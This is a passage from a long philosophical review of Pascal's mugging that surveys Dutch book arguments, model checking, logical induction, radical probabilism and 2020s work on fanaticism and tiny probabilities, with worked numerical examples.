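You have spent $70. If the morning is clear, you collect $60. If it is cloudy, you collect $20 and still hold the first bet, which will pay $100 if it rains. You now think rain has a 40% chance, so you sell that bet back for $40. Either way you get back $60 and lose $10.

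The loss is the main stake times the probability of the evidence times the gap between your planned probability and the one standard updating gives. Here that is $100 × 0.5 × 0.2 = $10. In the earlier portal example, the chance of seeing the portal is one in a billion, and seeing it raises your belief in the stranger to 1%. With those figures, the bookmaker reverses the bets and the loss is 10^−11 of the stake.

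The bookmaker has to know tonight what you will do tomorrow, because if you had moved to 80% instead, he would have had to pay $80 to buy back the first bet. *Dutch Book Arguments* credits this point to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen and concludes that the bets are an argument only against planning to break the rule. *Dutch book arguments and consistency* likewise finds that choosing a new probability after you have learned the evidence does not expose you to such bets, however you choose it.

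The plan needn't be certain, because the bookmaker can add a side bet that he wins if you don't follow through. But the argument assumes that you have some definite probability of changing your mind in a particular way, that you accept every bet that looks fair, and that money measures what you care about.

It is unclear how far this applies to Yudkowsky. He said he would stop trusting his prior, which is a plan of a sort, but he never named a new probability. If he has no idea what he would come to believe, the bookmaker doesn't know which bets to offer.

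### Checking a model against the data

Statisticians often discard a prior without having planned to. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi 2010, published in a journal in 2013) defends this habit. It treats the prior as one of the model's assumptions, which data can count against and which need not describe anyone's beliefs. After fitting a model, you use it to simulate new data. If the real data look unlike nearly all the simulations, something in the model is wrong, and you can reject the model even without a replacement.

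One of their examples comes from research on how income affects voting in the United States. Their first model let some states be more Republican than others but gave income the same effect everywhere. Graphs of survey data showed that this didn't fit. When they let the effect vary, they learned that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. Standard updating couldn't have taken them from the first model to the second, because the first ruled out any variation in the effect. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

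They also pointed to physics around 1900, when Mercury's orbit, the photoelectric effect and other anomalies had made it clear that physicists would have to give up some part of Newton's physics, before anyone had relativity or quantum mechanics. Yudkowsky's reaction to the portal, that he would have to rethink a lot of things, is much the same.

But the portal hardly tests the leverage penalty. Suppose two people each put the chance of a hallucinated or faked portal at one in a billion. One of them, a Muggle, puts the chance that the stranger is honest at one in a googolplex, and the other puts it at one in 10^11. The Muggle's total probability of seeing a portal is then 1 in a billion, and the other person's is 1.01 in a billion, so seeing one favours the second prior by a factor of only 1.01. Both people predicted the portal badly, so a check of this kind would give them both reason to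 reconsider, but the Muggle couldn't tell from it that the leverage penalty was the mistake.

Gelman and Shalizi don't offer a formula for the replacement model either. The statistician chooses one based on scientific knowledge and convenience, then checks it too. Their priors aren't degrees of belief, so the stranger can't ask how the statistician's model would change to show that the statistician secretly believes him and should pay in advance. But the statistician still needs a probability to decide whether to pay the five dollars, and the model no longer supplies one. According to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), a collection of commentaries, Gelman acknowledges that this philosophy is underdeveloped.

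### More surprise than expected

Arbital's *Strictly confused* describes a warning sign that you can calculate for a hypothesis without comparing it to a rival. The surprise of an observation is how improbable the hypothesis made it, measured in bits, so an observation with a probability of 1/8 carries three bits. A hypothesis is "strictly confused" if the data are much more surprising than you would expect if the hypothesis were true.

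If a coin is hypothesized to land heads 90% of the time, a head carries 0.15 bits of surprise and a tail 3.32, for an expected average of 0.469 bits per flip. Arbital uses 100 flips, but the effect is clearer with 1,000. The expected total is then about 469 bits, give or take about 30. If half the flips are tails, the total is 1,737 bits. You can tell that the hypothesis is probably wrong even if you have never considered that the coin might be fair.

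The test can miss a false hypothesis. If you believe the coin is fair, every sequence of 1,000 flips carries exactly 1,000 bits of surprise, including 1,000 heads in a row. No sequence is more surprising than you expected, so you'll reject the hypothesis only when you think of a better one, such as that the coin has two heads.

We can apply the test to the Muggle by asking only whether the sky will open today. If he gives this a one-in-a-billion chance, he expects about 0.00000003 bits of surprise from the answer, but he gets 30 when the portal appears, so he ought to be confused. But if eight billion people each have a one-in-a-billion chance of hallucinating a portal on a given day, about eight of them will be just as confused every day, even though nothing was wrong with their beliefs.

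Arbital treats confusion as a reason to look for an alternative, not as a way of calculating the alternative's probability. One commenter on the page called the concept "extra-Bayesian" because it takes into account data that you could have seen but didn't, and thought its supporters should admit this. The Muggle doesn't know what his search would turn up, so the stranger can't use his confusion to point to a definite future belief, and the Muggle can't use it to get a number to act on.

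### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

You might prepare for such a search by reserving some probability for explanations you haven't thought of. If you reserve one in a million, and guess that such an explanation would give you a one in a thousand chance of seeing a portal today, then the probability of seeing a portal for a reason you hadn't thought of is 10^−9. This is the same as the probability of seeing one because of a hallucination or trick. If a portal then opens in the sky, standard updating gives a probability of about 50% to "something I hadn't thought of".

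The weak point is the guess of one in a thousand, since a guess of one in ten would put you at 99% now. In a 2020 talk, Demski asked how anyone can make this work when "I don't have a good hypothesis" doesn't predict anything. Gelman and Shalizi warn that adding a "none of the above" hypothesis is more than a small technical repair, because it would generally change your other conclusions substantially, even if you could calculate how well it predicts the data.

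Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn, in *New Theory about Old Evidence* (2016), represent this catch-all hypothesis with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. When somebody thinks of a new theory, its probability is taken from the catch-all, and the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities stay the same. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), argue that these ratios can rationally change, because becoming aware of a new possibility can affect how you compare the old ones.

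This disagreement matters in the alley because by the time the portal opens, the stranger has already told you that he is a Matrix Lord and how many people he will save. If the old ratios have to stay fixed, he remains far more likely to be a lying Matrix Lord than an honest one, and you remain a Muggle. If they can change, an unfamiliar idea, perhaps one that exposes a flaw in Hanson's count, could make his honesty believable, though you would still have to decide how believable.

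You set the reserve aside before the portal opened, so it doesn't block payment in advance. If you would then give the stranger even a 1% chance of being honest, his imaginary update still works on you.

### Beliefs that change by thinking

In 2013 Yudkowsky had no formal theory to support his comparison with learning a lemma. Standard updating doesn't provide one, because it requires you to be at least as sure of a theorem as of the axioms that imply it, even if you haven't found the proof.

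*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a theory that treats beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The prices change each day while a slow program proves theorems. The theory requires that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit the market, where exploiting it roughly means making unlimited profits at limited risk. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) presents the same requirement in a shorter form.

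Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this requirement. If it has no quick way to calculate a distant digit of π, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to that digit being 7. When the calculation finishes, the probability moves towards 0 or 1. This supports Yudkowsky's point about the lemma, since an agent with limited computing power can reasonably change a probability just by thinking.

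It doesn't support his original prior as well. Suppose the price of some claim keeps falling although nobody can disprove it. A trader with one dollar spends 50 cents on shares when the price drops below 1/2, then 25 cents when it drops below 1/4, and so on. By the time the price reaches one in a googolplex, the trader has bought about 3.3 × 10^100 shares for less than a dollar. The algorithm's prices can't keep falling towards zero in this way, because the trader's possible winnings would have no limit.

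A stronger theorem sets a minimum for the probability that the algorithm eventually settles on. For any claim that the axioms don't refute, it is at least

C × 2^−κ,

where κ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the claim, and C is a positive constant that is the same for every claim. This is a complexity penalty, and it leaves no room for a leverage penalty, since a short program can name a googolplex. The constant C may be tiny, but the stranger can always name a number large enough to make up for it.

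The theorem applies to the stranger's claim only if you can write that claim as a statement that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. Garrabrant and colleagues show that their algorithm can learn about the physical world through such statements. But they define expected value only for bounded quantities, so their theory gives no way to value promises that can grow without limit.

The guarantees also apply only in the long run. You can alter the prices on any finite number of days and the market will still satisfy the requirement. So on the day the portal appears, the algorithm could assign the stranger's claim a probability of one in a googolplex or one in two. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical and its convergence bounds poor, so Yudkowsky can't use it to choose a new prior.

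### Demski's radical probabilism

*Radical Probabilism*, which Demski published in August 2020, uses the ideas of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey to draw a more general lesson from logical induction. According to Richard Bradley's *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, Jeffrey denied that there is an ideal, unbiased starting point for learning about the world. He also denied that a change of belief is justified only if you have become certain of something. For example, a glimpse of a cloth in dim light might make you 80% sure that it is red without making you certain of anything you could name. Demski was more interested in people who change their minds because they have had longer to think.

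Demski accepts that the betting argument works against people who know how they will update, but he thinks we often don't know. You may have decided in advance that if little green men landed in your yard, you would conclude that you were hallucinating. But if you saw a convincing proof that P equals NP, a claim in computer science that most experts believe is false, you might not know what to think until you had studied it. Demski calls this second kind of change "fluid updates" and sees nothing irrational in them.

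He then quotes Yudkowsky's passage about questioning a prior and recommends radical probabilism as a framework for doing so. He says it lets you revise your whole way of thinking without treating the change as being as extreme as rewriting your own program, the comparison Yudkowsky's critic had used.

Demski also describes a practical way of handling uncertain evidence, which he calls virtual evidence. You state how strong the evidence is without describing it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had strongly recommended this method over Jeffrey's updating rule. Suppose you give odds of 3 to 1 that an ancient artefact came from Earth and not from aliens. A metallurgist's tests favour Earth by 4 to 1, and an anthropologist's judgement favours aliens by 2 to 1. You can multiply these ratios to get odds of 6 to 1 for Earth without understanding either expert's methods.

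Any change from one set of probabilities to another can be written as an update on virtual evidence, as long as nothing starts at zero. Raising the probability of the stranger's claim from one in a googolplex to 1% takes virtual evidence of about a googolplex to 99. Radical probabilism allows this, but it also allows you to use a billion to one instead and remain a Muggle. Your beliefs must eventually settle down and, at least in logical induction, become well calibrated, but neither condition determines what you should believe while you are looking at the sky.

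Demski also keeps conservation of expected evidence, the condition that creates the difficulty for Yudkowsky. It requires your probability today to equal the average of the probabilities you expect to have later. If you are at 50% today and expect to be at 60% tomorrow on average, a bookmaker can buy a bet from you today and sell it back tomorrow at a higher average price, even without knowing what will change your mind.

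If you give a portal a probability of 10^−9 and expect to give the stranger's claim 1% after seeing one, the average of your possible later probabilities for the claim is at least 10^−11, the same figure the stranger obtained with his imaginary update. Demski doesn't discuss the demand for payment, but his rule supports the stranger's argument.

Being vague about the 1% doesn't help either, because the rule applies to the average of all the probabilities you might end up with. To stay near one in a googolplex today, you must expect to remain a Muggle almost without exception. Demski tells his readers not to break Bayes' theorem in predictable ways, and Yudkowsky predicts in his dialogue that he would break it. Radical probabilism can defend someone who gives up a prior because the portal surprises them, but not someone who foresees giving it up, keeps it anyway and refuses to pay.

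### Distrusting your later self

You can consistently foresee the change and still refuse only if you expect your later belief to be a mistake. Van Fraassen's principle of Reflection would rule this out by requiring you to give a claim a probability of 70% now, on the supposition that you will give it 70% later. Most philosophers reject this as a general requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from David Christensen in which you have just taken a drug that will convince you, an hour from now, that you can fly. Knowing this gives you no reason to think you will be able to fly.

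Van Fraassen's betting argument for Reflection closely follows the one for standard updating. In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rescorla (2016) objected that it works only if the bookmaker can read your later beliefs perfectly. People sometimes misjudge even their own beliefs. If the bookmaker misreads yours and doesn't offer the last bet, you may come out ahead, so the loss isn't certain. Rescorla found that people who follow a rule other than standard updating still face a certain loss even if the bookmaker can misread their beliefs, but he left open whether that shows they are irrational.

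Yudkowsky could therefore say that seeing the portal would overwhelm his judgment, as Christensen's drug would, and that he would be wrong to give the stranger's claim even a 1% probability. He could then keep his prior at one in a googolplex and would have no reason to pay the stranger before seeing the portal. But he would have to treat the cat response as a lapse to guard against, and on reflection he would agree with the Muggle.

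If Yudkowsky thinks instead that he would be seeing the question more clearly, he has to give that opinion some weight now. Demski similarly distinguishes a psychedelic pill that rewrites your beliefs, which you have no reason to trust, from further thought, which you normally trust. Nobody can be sure which of these a burning sky would resemble. If Yudkowsky allows even one chance in a trillion that seeing it would improve his thinking, and that he would then rightly give the stranger's claim a probability of 1%, his probability today is at least 10^−9 × 10^−12 × 10^−2 = 10^−23. With a googolplex lives on offer, that is still far more than enough for expected value to favor paying the stranger.

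## Philosophers on extreme priors and vast payoffs, 2020 to 2026

Expected value favours paying the stranger unless the probability of the payoff is astronomically small, so perhaps this rule for weighing gambles is wrong. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, proved that every rule for weighing gambles has at least one of three unattractive features.

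### Fifty thousand good trades

You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1%. You die that night after 50,000 trades, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

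Each trade seemed good, yet together they cost you a year of life for almost nothing. A theory of how to compare gambles can treat this in three ways:

- A reckless theory approves of the result. However good a certain payoff is, and however tiny a probability, there is some larger finite payoff that is better to have at that probability.
- A timid theory rejects one of the trades. At some point, no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
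- A non-transitive theory approves of every trade but not of the result. It allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof starts with any certain payoff. If the theory isn't timid, you can lower the probability slightly and make up for it with a larger payoff. Repeating this finitely many times can make the probability as low as you like. If "better than" carries over from step to step, the last gamble is better than the certain payoff, so the theory is reckless.

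Beckstead and Thomas mostly set the non-transitive option aside. For an agent that maximises expected value, being timid means having bounded utility. Suppose you value years with the bounded formula from the discussion of Mennen, with a ceiling worth a billion years. You would accept the devil's first twelve trades, which would give you a 98.8% chance of a trillion years, but you would refuse to swap this for a 98.7% chance of ten trillion.

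That refusal looks odd, and bounded utility also makes your choices depend on distant lives that you can't affect. Beckstead and Thomas raise another problem. If you are unsure which theory of value is correct and you maximise expected utility across the theories, any credence at all in a reckless theory makes you reckless too. Similarly, a one-in-a-million share of the complexity prior was enough to make a mixed prior exploitable.

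Reckless theories also have problems. Beckstead and Thomas argued against timid theories using the principle that adding the same distant lives to both options shouldn't change which is better. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) showed that the general form of this seemingly obvious principle leads to a contradiction.

Let W be a St Petersburg game that creates 2 happy people with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities as W but always create one person fewer (1, 3, 7, and so on). W is clearly better than either, so it should be better to run W both here and in a distant galaxy than to run X here and Y there.

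A separate coin flip can link the lotteries. If the coin lands heads, X creates one person and Y creates twice as many as W, minus one. If it lands tails, X and Y swap roles. Each still has the right probabilities, but together they always create twice as many people as W. Running both is therefore no worse than running W twice, which contradicts our earlier conclusion that it must be worse. Russell found that restricted versions of the idea can still support recklessness, and he left the question open.

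In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) uses a similar lottery to argue against recklessness. Suppose a reckless agent owns a ticket whose expected value is infinite, although every possible prize is finite. Whatever the agent wins, it will prefer to trade its prize for a new ticket with slightly worse prizes, because that ticket's expected value is also infinite. The agent is therefore certain to end up with a worse ticket than the one it started with.

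Tarsney concludes that a rational person cannot be completely reckless but can have bounded utility with a ceiling as high as they like. They can also leave open how far they would go. So one rational person can pay the mugger and another can refuse, even if they agree on all the probabilities. Tarsney takes those probabilities as given, so he doesn't address how likely the stranger is to be honest.

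### A prior that shrinks with the payoff

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that you can still maximize expected value and value every life equally if your prior for having a certain amount of influence shrinks in proportion to that amount. Philosophers usually dismiss this solution as "dogmatic", and the contributor wondered why so few of them defend it.

The solution doesn't refute the trilemma. The contributor accepted that the devil's trades would be just as troublesome if God told you the probabilities, and claimed only that real people rarely face such offers, because they can reject the probabilities that make the offers attractive.

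In practice, this is the leverage penalty without Hanson's count of who controls whom. It allows some long shots, such as voting in a close election among N people, where the chance of deciding the result is about 1/N and the benefit is about N, because you have positive evidence for the 1/N. The contributor wanted to block the argument that if you can't rule something out, you must give it a probability large enough to matter.

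The contributor conceded the complaint that this puts decisions before beliefs, but argued that Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, is in the same position. If you treat all sequences of coin flips as equally likely, you learn nothing from a long run of heads, as with Lindley's scientist and the hundred zeros. To learn anything, you have to assume in advance that simple patterns are more probable, and you can't justify that assumption from experience without circular reasoning.

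A commenter replied that many other assumptions also allow learning. For example, you could favour simple hypotheses in general but give a special bonus to one complicated theory you like. If usefulness were the only argument for Occam's razor, there would be little reason to prefer the ordinary version to this one. The contributor had no good answer. The comparison shows that everybody needs some unproved prior, but it doesn't favour a prior that falls as 1/N.

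### A thousand years in Heaven

The contributor expected evidence to overcome the initial scepticism in some cases. Standard updating allows this for finite payoffs, within the limits of the Muggle objection. But the contributor proposed a prior of exactly zero for infinite payoffs, which no evidence can change.

One commenter imagined waking up in what looks like the biblical Heaven and, after millennia there, still having to assign zero probability to its lasting forever. The contributor replied that insanity and hallucination would be much more likely explanations, which is also the Muggle's answer. The commenter granted that this answer deserved substantial weight, but not complete certainty.

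In the commenter's second case, nobody has a reason to doubt their sanity. Humanity settles space, finds that the evidence for an end to the universe was mistaken, and travels further than any finite model had allowed. Everyday life hardly changes, yet a person with a prior of zero must remain certain that it will all end. The contributor called this a very persuasive argument against zero probabilities.

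The contributor then fell back on a different account of probabilities, in which they describe how you choose between bets rather than how strongly you believe something. For example, calling the mugger's claim improbable means that, for the same prize, you would rather bet on a fair coin landing heads 1,000 times in a row than on the mugger telling the truth.

That preference puts the probability below 2^−1,000, or about 10^−301, which is not nearly low enough to justify refusing an offer of a googolplex lives. For that, you would have to prefer the prize for about 3.3 × 10^100 heads in a row. The commenter pointed out that the account also makes refusing harder to justify, because probabilities that only describe your decisions can't explain why those decisions are right. The contributor replied that evidence would still change the probabilities in the usual way, and that only the starting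 point was a free choice.

They also disagreed about Savage, whose consistency conditions lead to bounded utility. Savage doubted that any act has infinite expected utility, and he suggested ruling this out by assuming that utility has a ceiling. The contributor wanted to restrict probabilities instead. The commenter objected that Savage's conditions require you to rank every conceivable act, including acts that nobody will ever offer you.

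A simple construction supports the commenter. Suppose infinitely many states of the world have positive probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. If utility has no ceiling, you can imagine an act that pays at least 1/p₁ in the first state, 1/p₂ in the second, and so on. Each state then adds at least 1 to the act's expected utility, so the total is infinite. Lowering the probabilities doesn't prevent this, because you can imagine larger prizes to match.

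The contributor could respond by allowing only finitely many states, or by no longer requiring a ranking of every imaginable act. The second option seems fairly harmless in practice. But the contributor had relied on Savage to justify using probabilities at all, and would have to defend a weaker version of Savage's theory.

### Pascal plans ahead

Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022) is a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal tells his friend Arnauld about the wonderful deal he has just made. Arnauld warns him that a gang of muggers preys on people with unbounded utility, and asks whether he wouldn't rather decide today how to treat the muggers he meets tomorrow.

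Pascal sees that planning alone would not change what he does. Tomorrow's mugger will look a little different from today's, and his appearance might suggest a probability of 10^−12 or 10^−20 that he is honest. As long as Pascal expects to apply standard updating correctly, the best plan by his present beliefs is the policy he would follow without a plan. He would accept whenever that probability, multiplied by the promised days of happy life, exceeds the one day that his wallet is worth.

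Arnauld's worry is that Pascal will make mistakes. Suppose that half of all muggers deserve a probability of 10^−16 and the other half 10^−20, but Pascal can't tell them apart and guesses at random. The average probability is about 5 × 10^−17, whatever he guesses. Each mugger asks for his guess and then promises enough days to make the offer seem worth 1.5 days:

| Pascal's guess | Days promised | Expected days, using the average | Best plan |
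|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−16 | 1.5 × 10^16 | 0.75 | Refuse |
| 10^−20 | 1.5 × 10^20 | About 7,500 | Accept |

Pascal should therefore plan to refuse muggers who seem more honest and pay those who seem less honest. He finds this bizarre, and also objects that if he knows his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them and stay with the average. Arnauld replies that real people are partly reliable and can misjudge how reliable they are.

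Arnauld's more realistic model measures probabilities in powers of ten. The probability that a mugger's appearance really supports is centred on 10^−16, with a standard deviation of two powers of ten, and the error in Pascal's estimate has a standard deviation of three. According to Russell, Pascal should then divide an estimate of 10^−12 by 225. He would then refuse an offer that seems to return 100 times the value of his wallet, but not one that seems to return 1,000 times.

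These assumptions require an adjustment in the other direction. After an estimate of 10^−12, the true exponent has a mean of −14.8 and a variance of 36/13, or about 2.8. The average probability is much higher than 10^−14.8, because an exponent two above the mean raises the average far more than one two below lowers it. The average is about 10^−11.6, so Pascal should multiply his estimate by 2.6. Putting 13/36 in the formula instead of 36/13 produces Russell's figure of 225. In this model, Pascal should raise every estimate below about 4 × 10^−12, and following Arnauld's advice makes him easier to rob.

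With other assumptions, a discount may be correct, but Arnauld admits that it will always be finite. A mugger can therefore overcome it by promising more. The discount can still matter to a donor choosing between a well-understood charity and a speculative one, because nobody is adjusting the stakes to get around it.

The dialogue also applies to an agent that expects a portal to change its mind. If the agent trusts how it will update, planning ahead gives it no reason to refuse. If it expects to overreact, it can plan to discount its later belief, but no ordinary discount offsets a promise of a googolplex lives.

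### Muggers on the other side

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue differently. Their Pascal refuses to name one probability for every promise. Instead, he gives a promise of x days of bliss a probability of

1/(10^6 × (x + 1,000)),

which falls roughly in proportion to x, as under the leverage penalty. No single promise is then worth his wallet.

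The mugger responds by introducing his Boss. He says that if he was going to promise Pascal x days, 2^x others are silently promising him the same number. Pascal had assigned a probability of 1/2^x to the mugger promising x days, and the extra muggers exactly cancel that factor, so the expected number of days becomes infinite. Pascal thinks this story has only one chance in 10^18 of being true, but dividing an infinite expectation by 10^18 leaves it infinite.

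Pascal could switch to a probability that falls exponentially, but the mugger can always add to the story. Pascal would then have to keep changing his prior, and his only reason would be that he wants to keep his wallet. Refusing to give any probabilities seems equally arbitrary. The dogmatic solution has the same problem, because a prior that falls fast enough to defeat one story may be too high for the next.

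A stranger then asks what might happen if Pascal refuses. One of the mugger's companions might reward him with the same number of days of bliss for refusing. The mugger has drawn attention to one remote possibility, but Pascal can't think of any reason why paying should bring more bliss than refusing, so he can ignore both possibilities. Small probabilities still matter when they don't cancel, as with a car journey, which has a slight chance of making climate change worse and a smaller chance of making it better.

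Yudkowsky's readers suggested a similar cancellation in 2007, and it faced the same difficulty. With a googolplex days at stake, the two probabilities have to agree to within about one part in a googolplex for the cancellation to work. Someone can have no reason to think either probability is larger without knowing that they are so nearly equal.

Hiller and Hasan give a reason to think that Pascal's chance of bliss depends on whether he pays. A being with such powers would be unlikely to want a wallet, so the mugger's request is evidence against his story. If this makes bliss even slightly less likely after paying than after refusing, Pascal should sacrifice everything he has to avoid paying, which is no more sensible than handing over the wallet.

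Strong evidence still breaks the symmetry. The portal alone might not, because a being who rewards refusal could open it too. But suppose whoever opened the portal also borrows a coin from you twenty times and returns two each time, as promised. If a being who secretly rewards refusal would keep each promise only half the time, twenty kept promises favour an honest being over that one by about a million to one. The stranger in the dialogue allows for this, telling the mugger that if the two sides don't balance, "maybe he should take your offer".

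Ordinary evidence can convince Hiller and Hasan's Pascal, so he isn't a Muggle, and he doesn't need a prior of one in a googolplex. But once the evidence even slightly favours paying, he has no protection and should give up anything for a large enough promised payoff.

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek allows you to ignore outlandish possibilities, meaning those that occur only in models of the world you hardly believe. He compares the mugger with a warlord who is withholding medicine from millions of children. For your pocket change, she will release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Such snow is also extremely unlikely, but Kaczmarek would pay her because it fits what we know about the weather.

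Seeing the mugger work magic would force you to scrap your model of the world, and his claim might then no longer be outlandish. You could therefore refuse before the portal opens and pay afterwards, as Yudkowsky wanted, without ever giving the claim an astronomically small probability. The imaginary update doesn't undermine this position, because it shows only that the expected value is large, and Kaczmarek lets you disregard that. But you would be departing from expected value, and when you may do so depends on what counts as a model you hardly believe. The size of the promise would also count in full again once magic is part of your model.

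### Evidence of your own importance

A dispute about whether people alive today are unusually influential raises the Muggle's problem at more modest odds. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, treats you as a random draw from everyone still to come. If there will be a hundred trillion of them, your prior for being among the million most influential is one in 100 million, and raising it to one in ten takes a likelihood ratio of about ten million, or 23 bits. A randomised trial that only just reaches statistical significance provides a ratio of about 3, and MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about the future can do much better. He thinks it more likely that we seem so important because of faulty reasoning. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that this prior assumes a vast future, while people who think our time is decisive usually do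 so because humanity may soon die out. He argues that the prior should be the average of 1/N over all the populations that might exist, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average population. If there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, this alone gives you at least one chance in 77,000 of being among the million most influential, and about 13 bits would raise that to one in ten. But much of this larger prior comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out, so it doesn't show that anyone can prevent extinction.

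The philosopher David Thorstad, also sceptical of large claims about the future, argues in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025) that giving such claims even a 1% probability requires evidence. Defenders of such claims often say that a 1% chance of enormous stakes is enough to act on. Thorstad invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, and says he would happily give it a probability below 10^−100. Countless detailed stories about the future exclude one another, so most of them must be extremely improbable.

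Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad was criticising, replied that he had used 1% only to illustrate how expected value works. He also thought it far more credible that the risk of extinction is high now and will later fall than that anyone will face endless carols. Both points are fair, and the two philosophers still disagree about the evidence.

But Thorstad also quotes a blogger who suggests the future might contain 2^(10^15) happy minds and considers odds of one in a trillion. Even at Thorstad's probability of 10^−100, the expected number of minds would have about 300 trillion digits. Evidence about the future can settle whether a claim should get a probability of 1% or 10^−15, but only a prior that shrinks as the claimed number of minds grows can offset a number that large.
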